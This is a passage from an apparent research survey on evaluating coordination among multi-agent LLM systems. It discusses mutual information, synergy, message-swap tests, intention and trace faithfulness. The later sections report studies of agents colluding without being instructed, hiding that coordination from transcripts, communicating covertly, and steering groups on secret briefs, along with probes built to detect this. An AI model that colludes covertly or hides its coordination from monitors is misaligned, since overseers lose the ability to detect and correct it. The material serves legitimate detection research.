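Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, propose instead that the models recognise the game from their training data and reproduce what they learned about it. When they described the game to 14 models, most identified it as a coordination game and said that the best move after a success is to repeat it. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, respond that strictly following this advice would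 prevent a general consensus, since different pairs would lock in different letters. All the models they asked also answered that they were facing one opponent. This counts against the claim that the models were following a remembered route to consensus, but it doesn't rule out that training taught them the local habits, and neither explanation requires joint action.

The researchers then tested how stable a convention was by adding agents that always used the other of the two letters. The "stronger" letter is the one that populations of a given model chose more often on their own.

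| Model | Population | Committed agents needed to overturn the stronger letter | Committed agents needed to overturn the weaker letter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

A minority can succeed without persuading or organising the others, because separate best responses can be enough. Suppose each uncommitted agent chooses whatever most of its last five partners chose, which is its best response if those five are typical. If a fifth of the population is committed to the new letter, an agent has about a 6% chance of meeting at least three of them in five encounters. It then switches, which makes others more likely to switch. In a large population with random pairing, a committed share of about one-sixth is enough to convert everyone.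 With a memory of three encounters, which the Llama 3 agents had in this test, one-ninth is enough.

These thresholds are close to the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and for Llama 3's stronger letter. The other results differ more, partly because some models drift towards one letter. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents.

That drift is hard to predict from agents tested alone. On their first move, Llama 3.1 agents chose each letter about half the time, yet all 40 populations settled on the same letter. To measure how much a group would converge without acting together, an evaluator therefore has to run whole groups as a baseline.

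### Orders from a central program

Many multi-agent systems have an orchestrator, a central program that divides a task among the agents. If it tells one agent to take the odd hours and another to take the even hours, the two will never collide, even if neither knows that the other exists. When each agent does best by obeying as long as the other obeys, the orders work like the common signal in a correlated equilibrium. An agent that obeys an order that leaves it worse off may just be following instructions.

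Agents can still act jointly under central direction, as a ship's crew can under a captain. To tell whether they are, we can look at what they do when the orders run out or stop serving the common task. Suppose the orchestrator assigns two agents the same hour by mistake. An agent that only follows orders will start its job and collide with the other. An agent acting jointly with the other has a reason to check with it first, although it may also check just to save its own job.

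If all messages pass through the orchestrator, it is better for the evaluator to keep the messages and remove only the assignments, because removing the orchestrator entirely would make partners fail along with the other agents. The agents should also start with fresh memories and a new timetable, or they may keep following old orders.

### Controls

Each explanation predicts that a particular change will disrupt the agents' coordination.

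| Explanation | Change | Expected result if the explanation is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copies of one model | Replace one copy with a different model | Matching falls |
| Same prompt | Reword each agent's prompt separately | Matching falls |
| Focal point | Rename and reorder the options separately for each agent | Matching falls to chance |
| Learned convention | Bring in a partner that has learned another code | Agents mismatch until one of them adapts |
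| Central program | Remove its assignments but keep the agents' messages | Coordination stops, or old assignments persist |

Both failure and success in cross-play can mislead. Two models may fail even when both try to cooperate, because they use different codes, as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 did. Different models may also succeed because they share a habit. In one of Hayler and colleagues' games, programs written by different models scored almost perfectly because they all paired A with 1 and C with 2.

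Renaming options can change how agents behave. When Hayler and colleagues replaced "light on" and "light off" with "red light" and "blue light", GPT models removed the wall more often, although the payoffs were the same. An evaluator should therefore try several sets of names. If each agent sees five meaningless names in its own random order, with no names in common and no way to communicate, they should choose the same option in about 20% of single rounds. A much higher rate means some cue is still reaching both agents.

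Varying the prompts is important because an instruction can produce what looks like consideration for a partner. Hayler and colleagues told agents to avoid codes that an equivalent code could replace, and the agents then consistently removed the wall in Cat & Dog. Someone who hadn't seen the instruction might have thought Alice was allowing for Bob's uncertainty. A reworded prompt has to keep each agent's goal and payoffs the same, or the evaluator will be testing a different game.

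These changes can also take away what real partners use to coordinate, so after making them, the evaluator should give the agents a new problem and let them exchange messages. Gemini 3 Pro could then tell GPT-5.2 that the light means "cat". In Cat & Dog, separate optimisers would agree on a code just as readily, because they earn the same reward. The new problem should therefore also include a burden that only one agent bears, such as restarting the other's stalled job in their last encounter.

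## Measuring dependence between agents

A matching rate only counts how often two agents choose the same option. If one agent claims a resource whenever the other yields, and yields whenever the other claims, they never match, yet anyone who sees one choice can predict the other. Mutual information measures dependence of either kind. It is the average amount by which learning one agent's choice reduces the uncertainty about the other's. Its usual unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. For choices X and Y:

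I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

The sum covers every combination of choices. If the agents choose independently, p(x, y) equals p(x) p(y), every logarithm is 0, and the mutual information is 0.

Effective coordination can produce very little mutual information. Agents that follow the best symmetric signal in Hawk-Dove never fight, but the mutual information between their choices is only about 0.03 bits, because both play dove most of the time. Such small values are hard to detect in short logs. Even two agents choosing independently between two options will appear to share roughly 0.72/n bits in a log of n rounds, or 0.04 bits in 20 rounds. A measured value therefore means little until it is compared with what independent agents would produce in a log of the same length.

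### Information that only a combination carries

Suppose each of the two computing agents tosses its own fair coin to decide whether to take the block, and a round succeeds if exactly one of them takes it. Success is then the "exclusive or" (XOR) of their choices. Learning either agent's choice leaves the chance of success at 1/2, so each choice alone carries 0 bits about success, but the two together carry 1 bit. This is synergy, information about an outcome that the agents' actions carry only in combination. Its opposite is redundancy, where each action carries the same information, as when two agents always make the same choice.

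The agents in this example act independently. The synergy comes from the rule for success, so finding synergy about an outcome doesn't show that the agents are coordinating.

Measuring only pairs of agents can also miss a dependence altogether. Suppose agents 1 and 2 each toss a fair coin to decide whether to act, and agent 3 acts if and only if exactly one of them does. Every pair of choices is independent, but any two choices determine the third. *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026) looks for groups by linking pairs with high mutual information, and acknowledges that this method may miss such cases. It recommends using the method to screen for cases to inspect more closely, not as a standalone detector of collusion or intent.

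### Ten agents guessing a number

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) used synergy to study when a set of language-model agents becomes more than a collection of individuals. In each round, every agent guesses a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses have to add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, don't see each other's guesses and don't know how many agents are in the group. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

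Agents that all follow the same strategy usually fail. Suppose ten agents must each guess a number so that their guesses add up to 137. If they all guess 13, the total is 130, and if they all guess 14, it is 140, so they can go back and forth forever. They succeed if, for example, three stay at 13 while seven move to 14.

The main experiment used groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents, with 200 groups in each of three conditions:

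- In the *plain* condition, the prompt explained the game and recommended a binary search, which means guessing the midpoint of the range that is still possible.
- In the *persona* condition, each agent also had a character with a name, an occupation and a personality.
- In the *theory-of-mind* condition, agents had personas and an instruction to think about what others might guess, consider what roles they might be playing, and adjust to complement the group.

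Riedl converted each guess into its deviation from an equal share of the target. With a target of 137, the equal share is 13.7, so a guess of 15 has a deviation of +1.3. The deviations add up to the group's error. Because the games were short, Riedl reduced each quantity to "low" or "high" in the main analysis. In the formulas below, X is an agent's deviation, V is the group's error, t is the current round and t+1 is the next round.

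**Emergence capacity** measures what two agents' current guesses reveal about both of their next guesses. Riedl splits this information into four parts:

I(Xᵢ, Xⱼ at t; Xᵢ, Xⱼ at t+1) = unique to i + unique to j + redundancy + synergy

The group's score is the median synergy across all pairs, of which a group of ten has 45.

**The practical criterion** compares how well the group's error predicts its own next value with how well the agents predict it one by one:

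S = I(V at t; V at t+1) − Σ I(Xₖ at t; V at t+1)

A positive score means the whole predicts more than its parts added together. Redundancy lowers the score sharply. If ten agents alternate between 13 and 14 in step, the group's current error predicts its next error perfectly, which gives 1 bit of information. Each agent's guess also gives 1 bit about the group's next error, so S is 1 − 10 = −9.

**The coalition test** measures how much three agents together reveal about the group's next error, and how much of this goes beyond the best pair among them:

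I₃ = I(Xᵢ, Xⱼ, Xₖ at t; V at t+1)

G₃ = I₃ − the highest I₂ among the three pairs

Riedl also fitted a statistical model to see whether agents in a group differed consistently, for instance with one always guessing higher than the rest.

### Two ways to shuffle the data

Riedl compared these scores with scores from shuffled data. A row shuffle swaps the guesses within each round among the agents. The group's total stays the same, but no agent keeps a stable role, so if the score falls, the original score depended on which agent made which guess. A column shuffle rearranges the rounds in short blocks. The corrected score is the real score minus the median score across the shuffled versions.

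The paper's main text describes the column shuffle as breaking the alignment between agents. But according to its appendix, the shuffle moves whole rounds, so all the agents' guesses from the same round stay together. Beating this baseline shows that the order of the rounds matters, which could happen simply because ten agents each react to the same feedback. The two-round blocks used in the robustness tests cause another problem. If agents alternated perfectly between 13 and 14, the shuffle would leave their sequence unchanged, and their corrected score would be 0, the same as for agents guessing at random.

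Riedl therefore added a stricter baseline of simulated agents that each perform a binary search and ignore the others. Any synergy left after removing this baseline behaviour is harder to attribute to the shared feedback.

### What the groups did

The three conditions didn't differ significantly in how often groups found the number. On the practical criterion, only about 3.5% of groups had a significant result individually, fewer than the 5% expected by chance from a well-calibrated test. Combining the results from all groups gave very strong evidence of synergy in every condition, so the test may detect a tendency across hundreds of groups, but an evaluator can't use it to identify which groups have that tendency. After correction, the evidence was strongest in the plain condition, where nobody had asked the agents to consider each other.

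The results for emergence capacity depend heavily on the baseline. In the rows below, a low p-value is evidence of synergy. The last two rows come from a version of the analysis that uses three categories of guess instead of two.

| | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Groups with a significant result, main test | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| p-value after removing steady trends | 0.0004 | 0.000003 | 0.99 |
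| p-value after removing independent binary search | 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.025 |

Riedl sensibly gives most weight to the last row, because it comes closest to isolating synergy that separate reactions to feedback can't explain. But the result for every condition reverses between the last two rows. With only the simpler baseline, the theory-of-mind groups would have appeared to be the only ones without synergy.

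The coalition test separated the conditions more clearly. Corrected I₃ was close to 0 in the plain and persona groups and clearly positive in the theory-of-mind groups. Agents in the theory-of-mind groups also differed from each other most consistently. G₃ was about 0 in these groups, so three agents together provided no more information than the best pair. Riedl concludes that these agents had become an integrated group with complementary roles, held together by pairwise alignment.

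The agents may have acted together, but the measures don't show that they did. All the agents had the same goal, and the theory-of-mind prompt instructed them to estimate what the others would do and choose a guess to fit. A separate optimiser with that goal would do the same, since its best response is the guess that brings the expected total closest to the target. Separate optimisers and team reasoners can therefore both produce stable roles and a positive I₃. Riedl cautions against taking synergy as a sign of sophisticated cognition, because it also arises among simple learning agents.

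Synergy and redundancy are also only weakly linked to success. Neither predicted it on its own, although groups with more of both did better. The theory-of-mind prompt may have helped groups by increasing their synergy, but the estimate of this effect narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053).

### Weaker and stronger models

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen3 235B |
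| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success, plain | 11% | 53% | 60% | 51% |
| Success, persona | 14% | 59% | 75% | 71% |
| Success, theory of mind | 5.5% | 61% | 71% | 58% |
| Groups with consistent differences, plain | 86% | 68% | 64% | 89% |
| Groups with consistent differences, theory of mind | 80% | 86% | 86% | 97% |

Most groups of Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, got stuck overshooting and undershooting the target. Their agents still differed consistently in 86% of the plain groups, compared with 64% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which succeeded more than five times as often. So different habits aren't enough for a division of labour; they also have to fit together. On the practical criterion, the combined test found no evidence of synergy for either model, despite the gap in their success.

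Qwen3 agents often got stuck in reasoning loops when the feedback contradicted their binary search, and Riedl had to add an instruction telling them to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering. In three of the four models, agents succeeded less often with the theory-of-mind prompt than with personas alone.

### Gains that may be noise

Many developers skip these measures and infer coordination from improved results. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, 2026) measured how large an improvement can appear without any coordination.

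The experiment used 100 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as both the assistant and the customer. The assistant attempted each task twice. One setup had no coordination, while the other two stored the last actions of failed attempts and used them to warn later ones. The "pull" setup put a summary in the agent's prompt, and the "intercept" setup added a warning when the agent repeated a stored action. The store was empty on the first attempt, so the no-coordination and intercept setups were equivalent at that point, and any difference between them had to be noise.

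Kaliyev and Maryanskyy compared the setups task by task. In the first run, 21 tasks succeeded only without coordination, 11 succeeded only with intercept, and 68 had the same result in both, a gap of 10 percentage points in favor of no coordination. In the second run, 13 tasks succeeded only without coordination and 13 only with intercept, so the gap was 0. Pooling the runs gives a gap of 5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 12. The pull setup's success rate was 18 points higher than intercept's in the first run, which was significant even after correction for multiple comparisons, but 3 points lower in the second.

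The runs can differ even though the researchers set the model's sampling temperature to 0 to minimise randomness. The provider offers no way to fix the random seed, and the conversations diverge once the simulated customer words its opening message differently. In the first run, all three setups succeeded on 54% of tasks on the second attempt, when warnings were available.

Kaliyev and Maryanskyy compare these figures with ten published gains from multi-agent designs, taken from eight papers. Seven of the gains are below 12 points, and another is between 12 and 15, the upper limit for their largest pooled gap. The comparison shows that a gain of a few points needs to be checked against a repeated run of the same setup. It can't show that any of the ten gains is noise, as they acknowledge, because the papers used different models, tasks and scoring scales. In smaller trials of 30 tasks, the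 noise varied from about 0 for Haiku on airline tasks to as much as 20 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the original kind of task. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of 5 points, a researcher would need to run about 1,000 tasks under both setups, and this part of τ²-bench has 114.

Even a gain that survives repetition may not come from coordination. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) point out that multi-agent designs often use more tool calls, longer transcripts or more context than the single agent they are compared with, and that the extra information could explain the improvement. They tested five designs on 100 prediction-market questions, using the same model, tools and prompt template for each. No difference between any two designs remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

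Before running a perturbation test, such as stalling one agent's job to see whether the other helps, an evaluator should run the undisturbed condition at least twice to learn how much the agents' behaviour normally varies.

### Messages that change nothing

Mutual information is symmetric, so it can't show which agent influences the other, or whether either does. To measure influence, an evaluator has to change what one agent does or sends and see whether the other responds. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) applied this idea to training by giving an agent extra reward when its action changes what another agent does. On average, this encourages agents to increase the mutual information between their actions, so high dependence between agents trained this way may only reflect their reward.

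Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, distinguished *positive signalling*, where an agent's messages are related to what it sees or does, from *positive listening*, where messages change the receiver's behaviour. They trained pairs of agents on games with random payoffs, in which each agent could send a free message before acting. The senders' messages predicted their own next actions, as if announcing their plans, but did so just as well when the researchers replaced every message with a random one before it arrived, throughout training. The score was 0.20 in both cases for games with two actions.

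No agent could have learned anything from the scrambled messages. The correlation arose because each agent used the same network layers to choose its actions and its messages. Those layers grouped situations by the action they called for, so the messages followed the same grouping. When each agent used separate networks for actions and messages, the score fell to 0.03.

Lowe and colleagues proposed the *causal influence of communication* to measure directly how much a message affects the receiver's action. In each game, they kept everything else fixed, tried every possible message, and recorded how likely the receiver was to take each action. They then computed the mutual information between message and action and averaged it over games. In 89% of the two-action games, and nearly all the larger ones, changing the message had almost no effect on the receiver's action.

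The order of these steps matters. Suppose the payoffs lead the receiver to do what the message suggests in half of the games and the opposite in the rest. Pooling all the games before computing the mutual information then gives 0, even though the message determines the action in every game. This has the same structure as the XOR example, with the type of game as the second bit.

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) applied similar swaps to language models in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*. They tested four small models in repeated games, including Snowdrift, which has the same order of payoffs as Hawk-Dove. When agents could exchange one sentence before each round, they changed their action between rounds 19% of the time, compared with 64% without messages. The researchers then replayed decisions with the same history but a different message, such as unrelated text or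 the agent's own words attributed to its partner. In Qwen 2.5 7B, messages made each choice more certain and kept its probabilities steadier between rounds. Such a replay measures a message's effect on the next choice but not on later rounds, which that choice would also change.

Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, studied agents that pass internal numerical states to each other instead of text. When Qwen3-4B solved school maths problems, adding the channel lowered accuracy by only 1 percentage point, because the harm from receiving any message nearly cancelled the benefit of its content. A message about a different problem lowered accuracy by 6.2 points compared with no message, and replacing it with a message about the right problem raised accuracy by 5.2 points. The receiver did about as well with a message it had generated itself, so there was no clear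 evidence that it needed a second agent.

*Beyond Final Accuracy* (2026) takes a similar precaution with text messages. It shows the receiver the same earlier reasoning and answer in every condition, so that only the message differs.

One agent can influence another without the two acting jointly. In Hawk-Dove, an agent that announces "I'm taking everything" may reliably cause the other to yield. The message then has a large causal effect, but the other agent yields only to avoid a fight.

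### Two counterexamples

Suppose both agents in Hawk-Dove see the same coin flip. On heads, agent 1 plays hawk and agent 2 plays dove, and on tails they switch. Each agent plays each action half the time, and either agent's action can be inferred from the other's. The two outcomes each contribute ½ log₂(0.5/0.25), or half a bit, so the mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum for two actions. Yet following the coin is a correlated equilibrium, so the agents need not have any joint intention.

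Once we take the coin into account, no dependence remains, because if we know how it landed, we learn nothing more about one agent by seeing the other. This doesn't show that the agents are optimising separately, since two friends who had agreed to let the coin decide would produce the same log, with 1 bit of dependence before taking the coin into account and 0 bits after.

Mutual information can also be zero when agents act jointly. Two team reasoners in Hi-Lo both choose high in every round. Mutual information can't exceed the uncertainty in either agent's choice, and neither choice is uncertain, so it is 0 bits. An evaluator could make the recorded choices vary by randomly placing the high option on the left or the right. The log of left and right choices would then contain 1 bit of mutual information, but it would come entirely from the display that both agents see, and separate optimisers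 who always choose high would produce it too.

Synergy does no better. In the table, success means that exactly one agent claims the resource or, in Hi-Lo, that both choose high.

| Pair | Mutual information between choices | Synergy about success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each tosses its own coin between hawk and dove | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Both follow one public coin | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Both alternate between hawk and dove in step | 1 bit | 0 bits |
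| Both always choose high in Hi-Lo | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Only the pair with no coordination has any synergy. The pair with the public coin succeeds every time, so their choices give no information about whether they will succeed.

Lorè and colleagues found that when agents couldn't exchange messages, both agents in 583 of 600 Qwen 2.5 7B pairs changed their action after every round of Snowdrift. In 88% of those pairs, the agents alternated in step, both cooperating in one round and both defecting in the next. With the study's payoffs, this earned each agent 1.5 points a round, when steady cooperation would have earned 3. The agents weren't copying each other's last move, since two agents that do so never alternate in step. Two copies of one model with the same habit can therefore have the maximum mutual information between their actions while both earn less than they would by cooperating.

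### Which verdicts the numbers support

Mutual information can justify rejecting the claim that two agents choose independently, provided the log is long enough and the baseline includes everything both agents could see. The result is most useful when dependence remains after the evaluator has accounted for the prompt, the feedback, the timetable and the history of play. Two agents that choose separately from the same inputs should show no dependence after this adjustment, even if they are copies of each other. If some dependence remains, either the agents have a channel the evaluator doesn't know about or the records leave out something they both saw.

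Swapping messages supports a narrower causal claim, that a message or its content changed what the receiver did in the situations tested. If scrambling the messages changes nothing, the agents aren't coordinating through the content of those messages, however cooperative it sounds. They could still be carrying out an earlier agreement or coordinating in some other way.

These numbers are not enough to establish whether agents are acting jointly, because partners and separate optimisers can produce the same values. They also don't establish that a group behaves as one agent, which requires a one-agent causal model that predicts what the group does after interventions. They are more useful for choosing where to intervene. If two of fifty computing agents still depend on each other after the evaluator controls for the timetable, it makes sense to look for a channel between them and then stall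 one agent's job to see what the other does.

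## Messages, reasoning traces and internal states as evidence

Stalling one agent's job shows how the other agent responds, but most accounts of joint action also require an intention behind the behaviour. People disagree about whether AI agents can have intentions, and the answer affects what an agent's messages and internal states could be evidence of.

### Do AI agents have intentions?

On a functional view, an intention is whatever plays the role in planning that Bratman describes. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) includes among an intention's roles pushing the agent to find means, pushing it to keep its plans consistent, and tracking its own success. Language-model agents may partly fill these roles. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes agents built by placing a language model inside a larger program that lets them observe, reflect and make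 long-term plans.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) explains that an agent with an intention doesn't reconsider every possible action at every moment. Suppose the waiting agent in the computing-time example stores the note "leave the odd hours to agent 1". The note works much like an intention if the agent then fits its own jobs into the even hours, turns down work that would clash and checks that the arrangement is holding. It doesn't work like one if the agent reads it every hour and then takes whichever option has the highest payoff.

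Planning may be too strict a requirement for intention. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) uses a legal definition, under which someone intends a result if they want it, believe their act might bring it about, and act because of that belief. A program that has only learned which actions earn rewards might meet this definition, although the paper concedes that this may stretch the word "belief".

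The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" is a way of predicting a system's behavior by attributing beliefs and goals to it. For example, it is often easier to predict a chess program by saying that it wants to protect its queen than by tracing its code. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, stress that this is a practical strategy that assumes nothing about what the program is really like. An evaluator who thinks that having an intention is nothing more than being predictable in this way would only ask which description predicts best.

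Freire and colleagues themselves find no strong evidence that language models have the intentionality people attribute to them. They use the term "linguistic pareidolia" for perceiving a mind in fluent text, as people see faces in clouds. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes an argument by Barandiaran and Almendros that current language models aren't agents, because an agent must set its own boundaries and have norms that come from its own conditions of existence. Christian List's conditions for agency, which he and Pettit also apply to groups, are much easier to meet, and he thinks electronic hardware could satisfy them.

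Suppose two agents restart each other's stalled jobs and reject options that would wreck the other's work. On the functional view, they may share an intention, but only if their plans or internal states produce this behaviour in the right way. On the predictive view, they share one if treating them as partners predicts their behaviour in new situations better than treating them as separate optimisers. A sceptic would say that they aren't acting jointly in Bratman's or Gilbert's sense, because neither intends anything. The sceptic could still accept that their actions have a collective goal, since Butterfill and Sinigaglia's account doesn't require intentions.

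### Intention as a reason for acting

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention by the reasons for which an agent makes its choice. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome if another action would be just as good for the agent, were that action guaranteed to cause the outcome too. Alice intends to make her plants grow when she waters them, because she wouldn't bother if they were certain to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He intends to collect the insurance, because he wouldn't start the fire if he were going to get the money regardless. But he would still start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

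Sometimes several outcomes together provide the reason. The formal definition therefore looks for the smallest set of outcomes, Y, that satisfies this condition for some alternative policy π′:

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′, with Y held at the values π would have produced

Here π is the agent's actual policy, its rule for choosing actions. The full definition also limits the guarantee to circumstances in which the agent's choice makes a difference.

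We can apply this to agent 2's choice of dove when agent 1 plays hawk. Agent 1 gets 3 and agent 2 gets 0, whereas each would get −5 in a fight. The table compares an agent 2 that values only its own payoff with one that values the sum of both agents' payoffs.

| Guarantee if agent 2 plays hawk | Value of hawk if agent 2 is self-interested | Value of hawk if agent 2 values the total |
| --- | --- | --- |
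| None | −5 | −10 |
| Agent 1 still gets 3 | −5 | −2 |
| Agent 2 still gets 0 | 0 | −5 |
| Both | 0 | 3 |

If agent 2 is self-interested, dove is worth 0 to it. Hawk would be just as good if agent 2 were guaranteed 0 for itself, so it intends only to avoid its own loss, and agent 1's gain is a side effect. If agent 2 values the total payoff, dove is worth 3 to it, and hawk would be just as good only if agent 1's gain were guaranteed as well, so agent 2 intends both outcomes. The definition therefore distinguishes intending an outcome from expecting it, a distinction that Bratman's reply to Gold and Sugden relies on.

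Ward and colleagues' definition of intention doesn't separate a team reasoner from an altruist, since both may value agent 1's payoff. It also counts the means to an end as intended, so a selfish agent that needs its partner to succeed intends its partner's success. The definition is restricted to a single decision, so it doesn't establish that two agents' intentions interlock.

An evaluator usually doesn't know what an agent values, so the paper adds a behavioural version, in which the evaluator fixes the outcome and checks whether the agent changes what it does. The two versions agree if the agent always makes the best choice after such a change and only switches policy for a strict gain. Ward and colleagues apply the test to a program that learned a video game in which the coin was always at the far end of the level. When other researchers put the coin right in front of it, the program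 still went to the end, so getting the coin hadn't been its reason for going there. Ward and colleagues also told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It stopped steering the conversation once the user had said the word, but kept going if the user said "apple" instead.

For the computing agents, the evaluator could tell the helper that the system will restart its partner's job automatically. If the helper then leaves the job alone, it probably helped earlier in order to get the job restarted, though perhaps for its own benefit. If it restarts the job anyway, it may be acting out of habit or treating the guarantee as unreliable.

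The guarantee must not change anything else. In another test, GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make it. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may instead have revealed what the text was about, or changed how GPT-4 weighed being helpful against avoiding harm.

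*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies this definition of intention to a system's design, asking whether the system is structured as it is in order to cause an outcome. This shifts attention from the agent to its developer. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) treats intention as a matter of degree, with an "intention quotient" and a measure of agency. His method examines a past action by generating counterfactual versions of what happened, so it is better suited to investigating an incident than to planning a test.

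### What to look for in the text

Agents that work through language send each other messages and often write a reasoning trace (or chain of thought) before they answer or act. What counts as a sign of joint action in this text depends on the criterion.

| Criterion | In messages | In reasoning traces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared intention | Offers of help, warnings that plans clash | The agent looks for ways to protect the other's part |
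| Team reasoning | Proposals that assign each agent a part | The agent compares combinations of actions by their result for the pair |
| Gilbert's joint commitment | Agreement, requests for release, objections to a breach | The agent treats the agreement as a reason to stay when leaving pays more |
| Joint persistent goal | Notice that the goal is achieved, impossible or pointless | The agent plans to tell its partner before it stops |

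"We should let agent 1 go first, or I'll lose five points" is individual reasoning despite the "we", because the agent's reason is its own score. "Agent 1 goes first and I go second, because then both jobs finish" fits team reasoning better.

Even a sentence with the right reasoning is weak evidence of joint action, because language models learn from human writing how people in teams talk. A model can offer help because such offers usually come at that point in a conversation. Its prompt may also include a statement that it belongs to a team. Freire and colleagues discuss a proposal by Murray Shanahan and others to treat a model's dialogue as role-play, and a model playing a teammate will write what a teammate would write.

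The absence of explicit coordination in a transcript is also weak evidence that agents did not collude. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) examined an environment in which agents colluded without being instructed to. The agents stated their coordination in the transcript in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes.

### Is the stated reason the real one?

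A trace is *faithful* if it correctly describes what led the model to its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) requires the written steps to be causally relevant and the conclusion to depend on them. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the typical failure, in which a misleading hint in the prompt changes the model's answer but the trace never mentions the hint.

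Reasoning traces often omit hints that the model used. According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models revealed their use of a hint in only 1 to 20% of cases. The same paper cites a 2026 study by Young of 12 open-weight models, whose faithfulness ranged from 39.7 to 89.9% and depended more on how they were trained than on their size. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than their non-reasoning counterparts, but it used only one kind of hint, which tested whether models defer to the user.

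Other researchers test whether the steps a model does write affect its answer. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) changes a model's internal activations at a written step in a way that should switch the answer to a specific alternative if the step matters. In Qwen3-4B, 76.9% of steps passed this test, compared with 11.3% for changes at random positions. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, 54.8% passed, and the rate fell from 68% on problems with two reasoning steps to 30% on problems with six.

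The two kinds of test detect different faults. A trace might omit the consideration that mattered most even if every step in it affects the answer. For example, the waiting agent could write three sound steps about finishing both jobs and omit that it would lose 5 in a collision. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) similarly found that concepts inside five models that causally supported an answer didn't always appear in the trace.

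Most of these tests use questions with a known answer. Few examine why an agent helped or waited, so the percentages shouldn't be applied directly to traces about cooperation. The hint experiments are probably the closest comparison, because they also test whether a model reveals what influenced it.

### Changing the written plan

An evaluator can check whether an agent's stated plan affects its actions by altering the plan. Suppose agent 2's trace concludes that agent 1 should have the odd hours and agent 2 the even ones. The evaluator swaps the hours in the trace, leaves the rest of the prompt alone and lets agent 2 continue. If agent 2 still waits in the odd hours, the written plan probably didn't determine its choice, although agent 2 may have noticed the change and worked out the original plan again.

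If agent 2 follows the altered plan, that suggests the plan guides its action, but the agent may only be following the last thing it read. Editing the text also tends to exaggerate how much a trace matters. In Qwen3-4B, the usual text-editing test put the share of steps that mattered at 88.2%, about 11 points higher than the internal test. To make the result easier to interpret, the evaluator can also reword the plan without changing its meaning, which should not change what the agent does, and insert a plan that would ruin both jobs. If the agent carries out the ruinous plan, it is following the text regardless of its goal.

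Editing the reason while keeping the plan the same is more useful for identifying joint action. One copy of agent 2 gets a trace in which the reason for waiting is "because then both jobs finish", and another gets one in which it is "because a collision would set my job back". Both then learn that collisions no longer harm agent 2's job but still crash agent 1's. If the choice depends on the written reason, the first copy should keep waiting and the second should take the block. If both do the same thing, the choice probably doesn't depend on the written reason.

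This still tests only a reason that the evaluator supplied. To find out whether the agent's own reason works the same way, the evaluator has to leave the agent's original trace in place, make the same change to the collisions, and compare the agent's choice with those of the two edited copies.

### Looking inside the agents

Researchers can also train a *probe*, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input instead of its text. Most of the work on probes for groups of agents concerns collusion. Rose and colleagues trained probes on committee discussions in which some agents had instructions to collude, and combined the scores of all the agents in a group. They then tested the probes on a card game in which the colluding agents communicated covertly. For each of four models, the best method reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. (AUROC is the chance that a detector gives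 a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.) Claude Sonnet, given the transcripts and some examples from the probes' training data, caught 11 of 20 collusive games.

The probes behind those results may have detected instructions to collude rather than collusion itself. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, point out that in the original committee benchmark every colluder had such instructions and no honest agent did. They built a benchmark to separate colluding from being instructed to collude. Groups of three to eight agents discussed a case for four rounds and then voted. Some agents received a secret brief to steer the group towards the worse option. Others received the same brief plus a note that they had decided not to follow it, and they refused.

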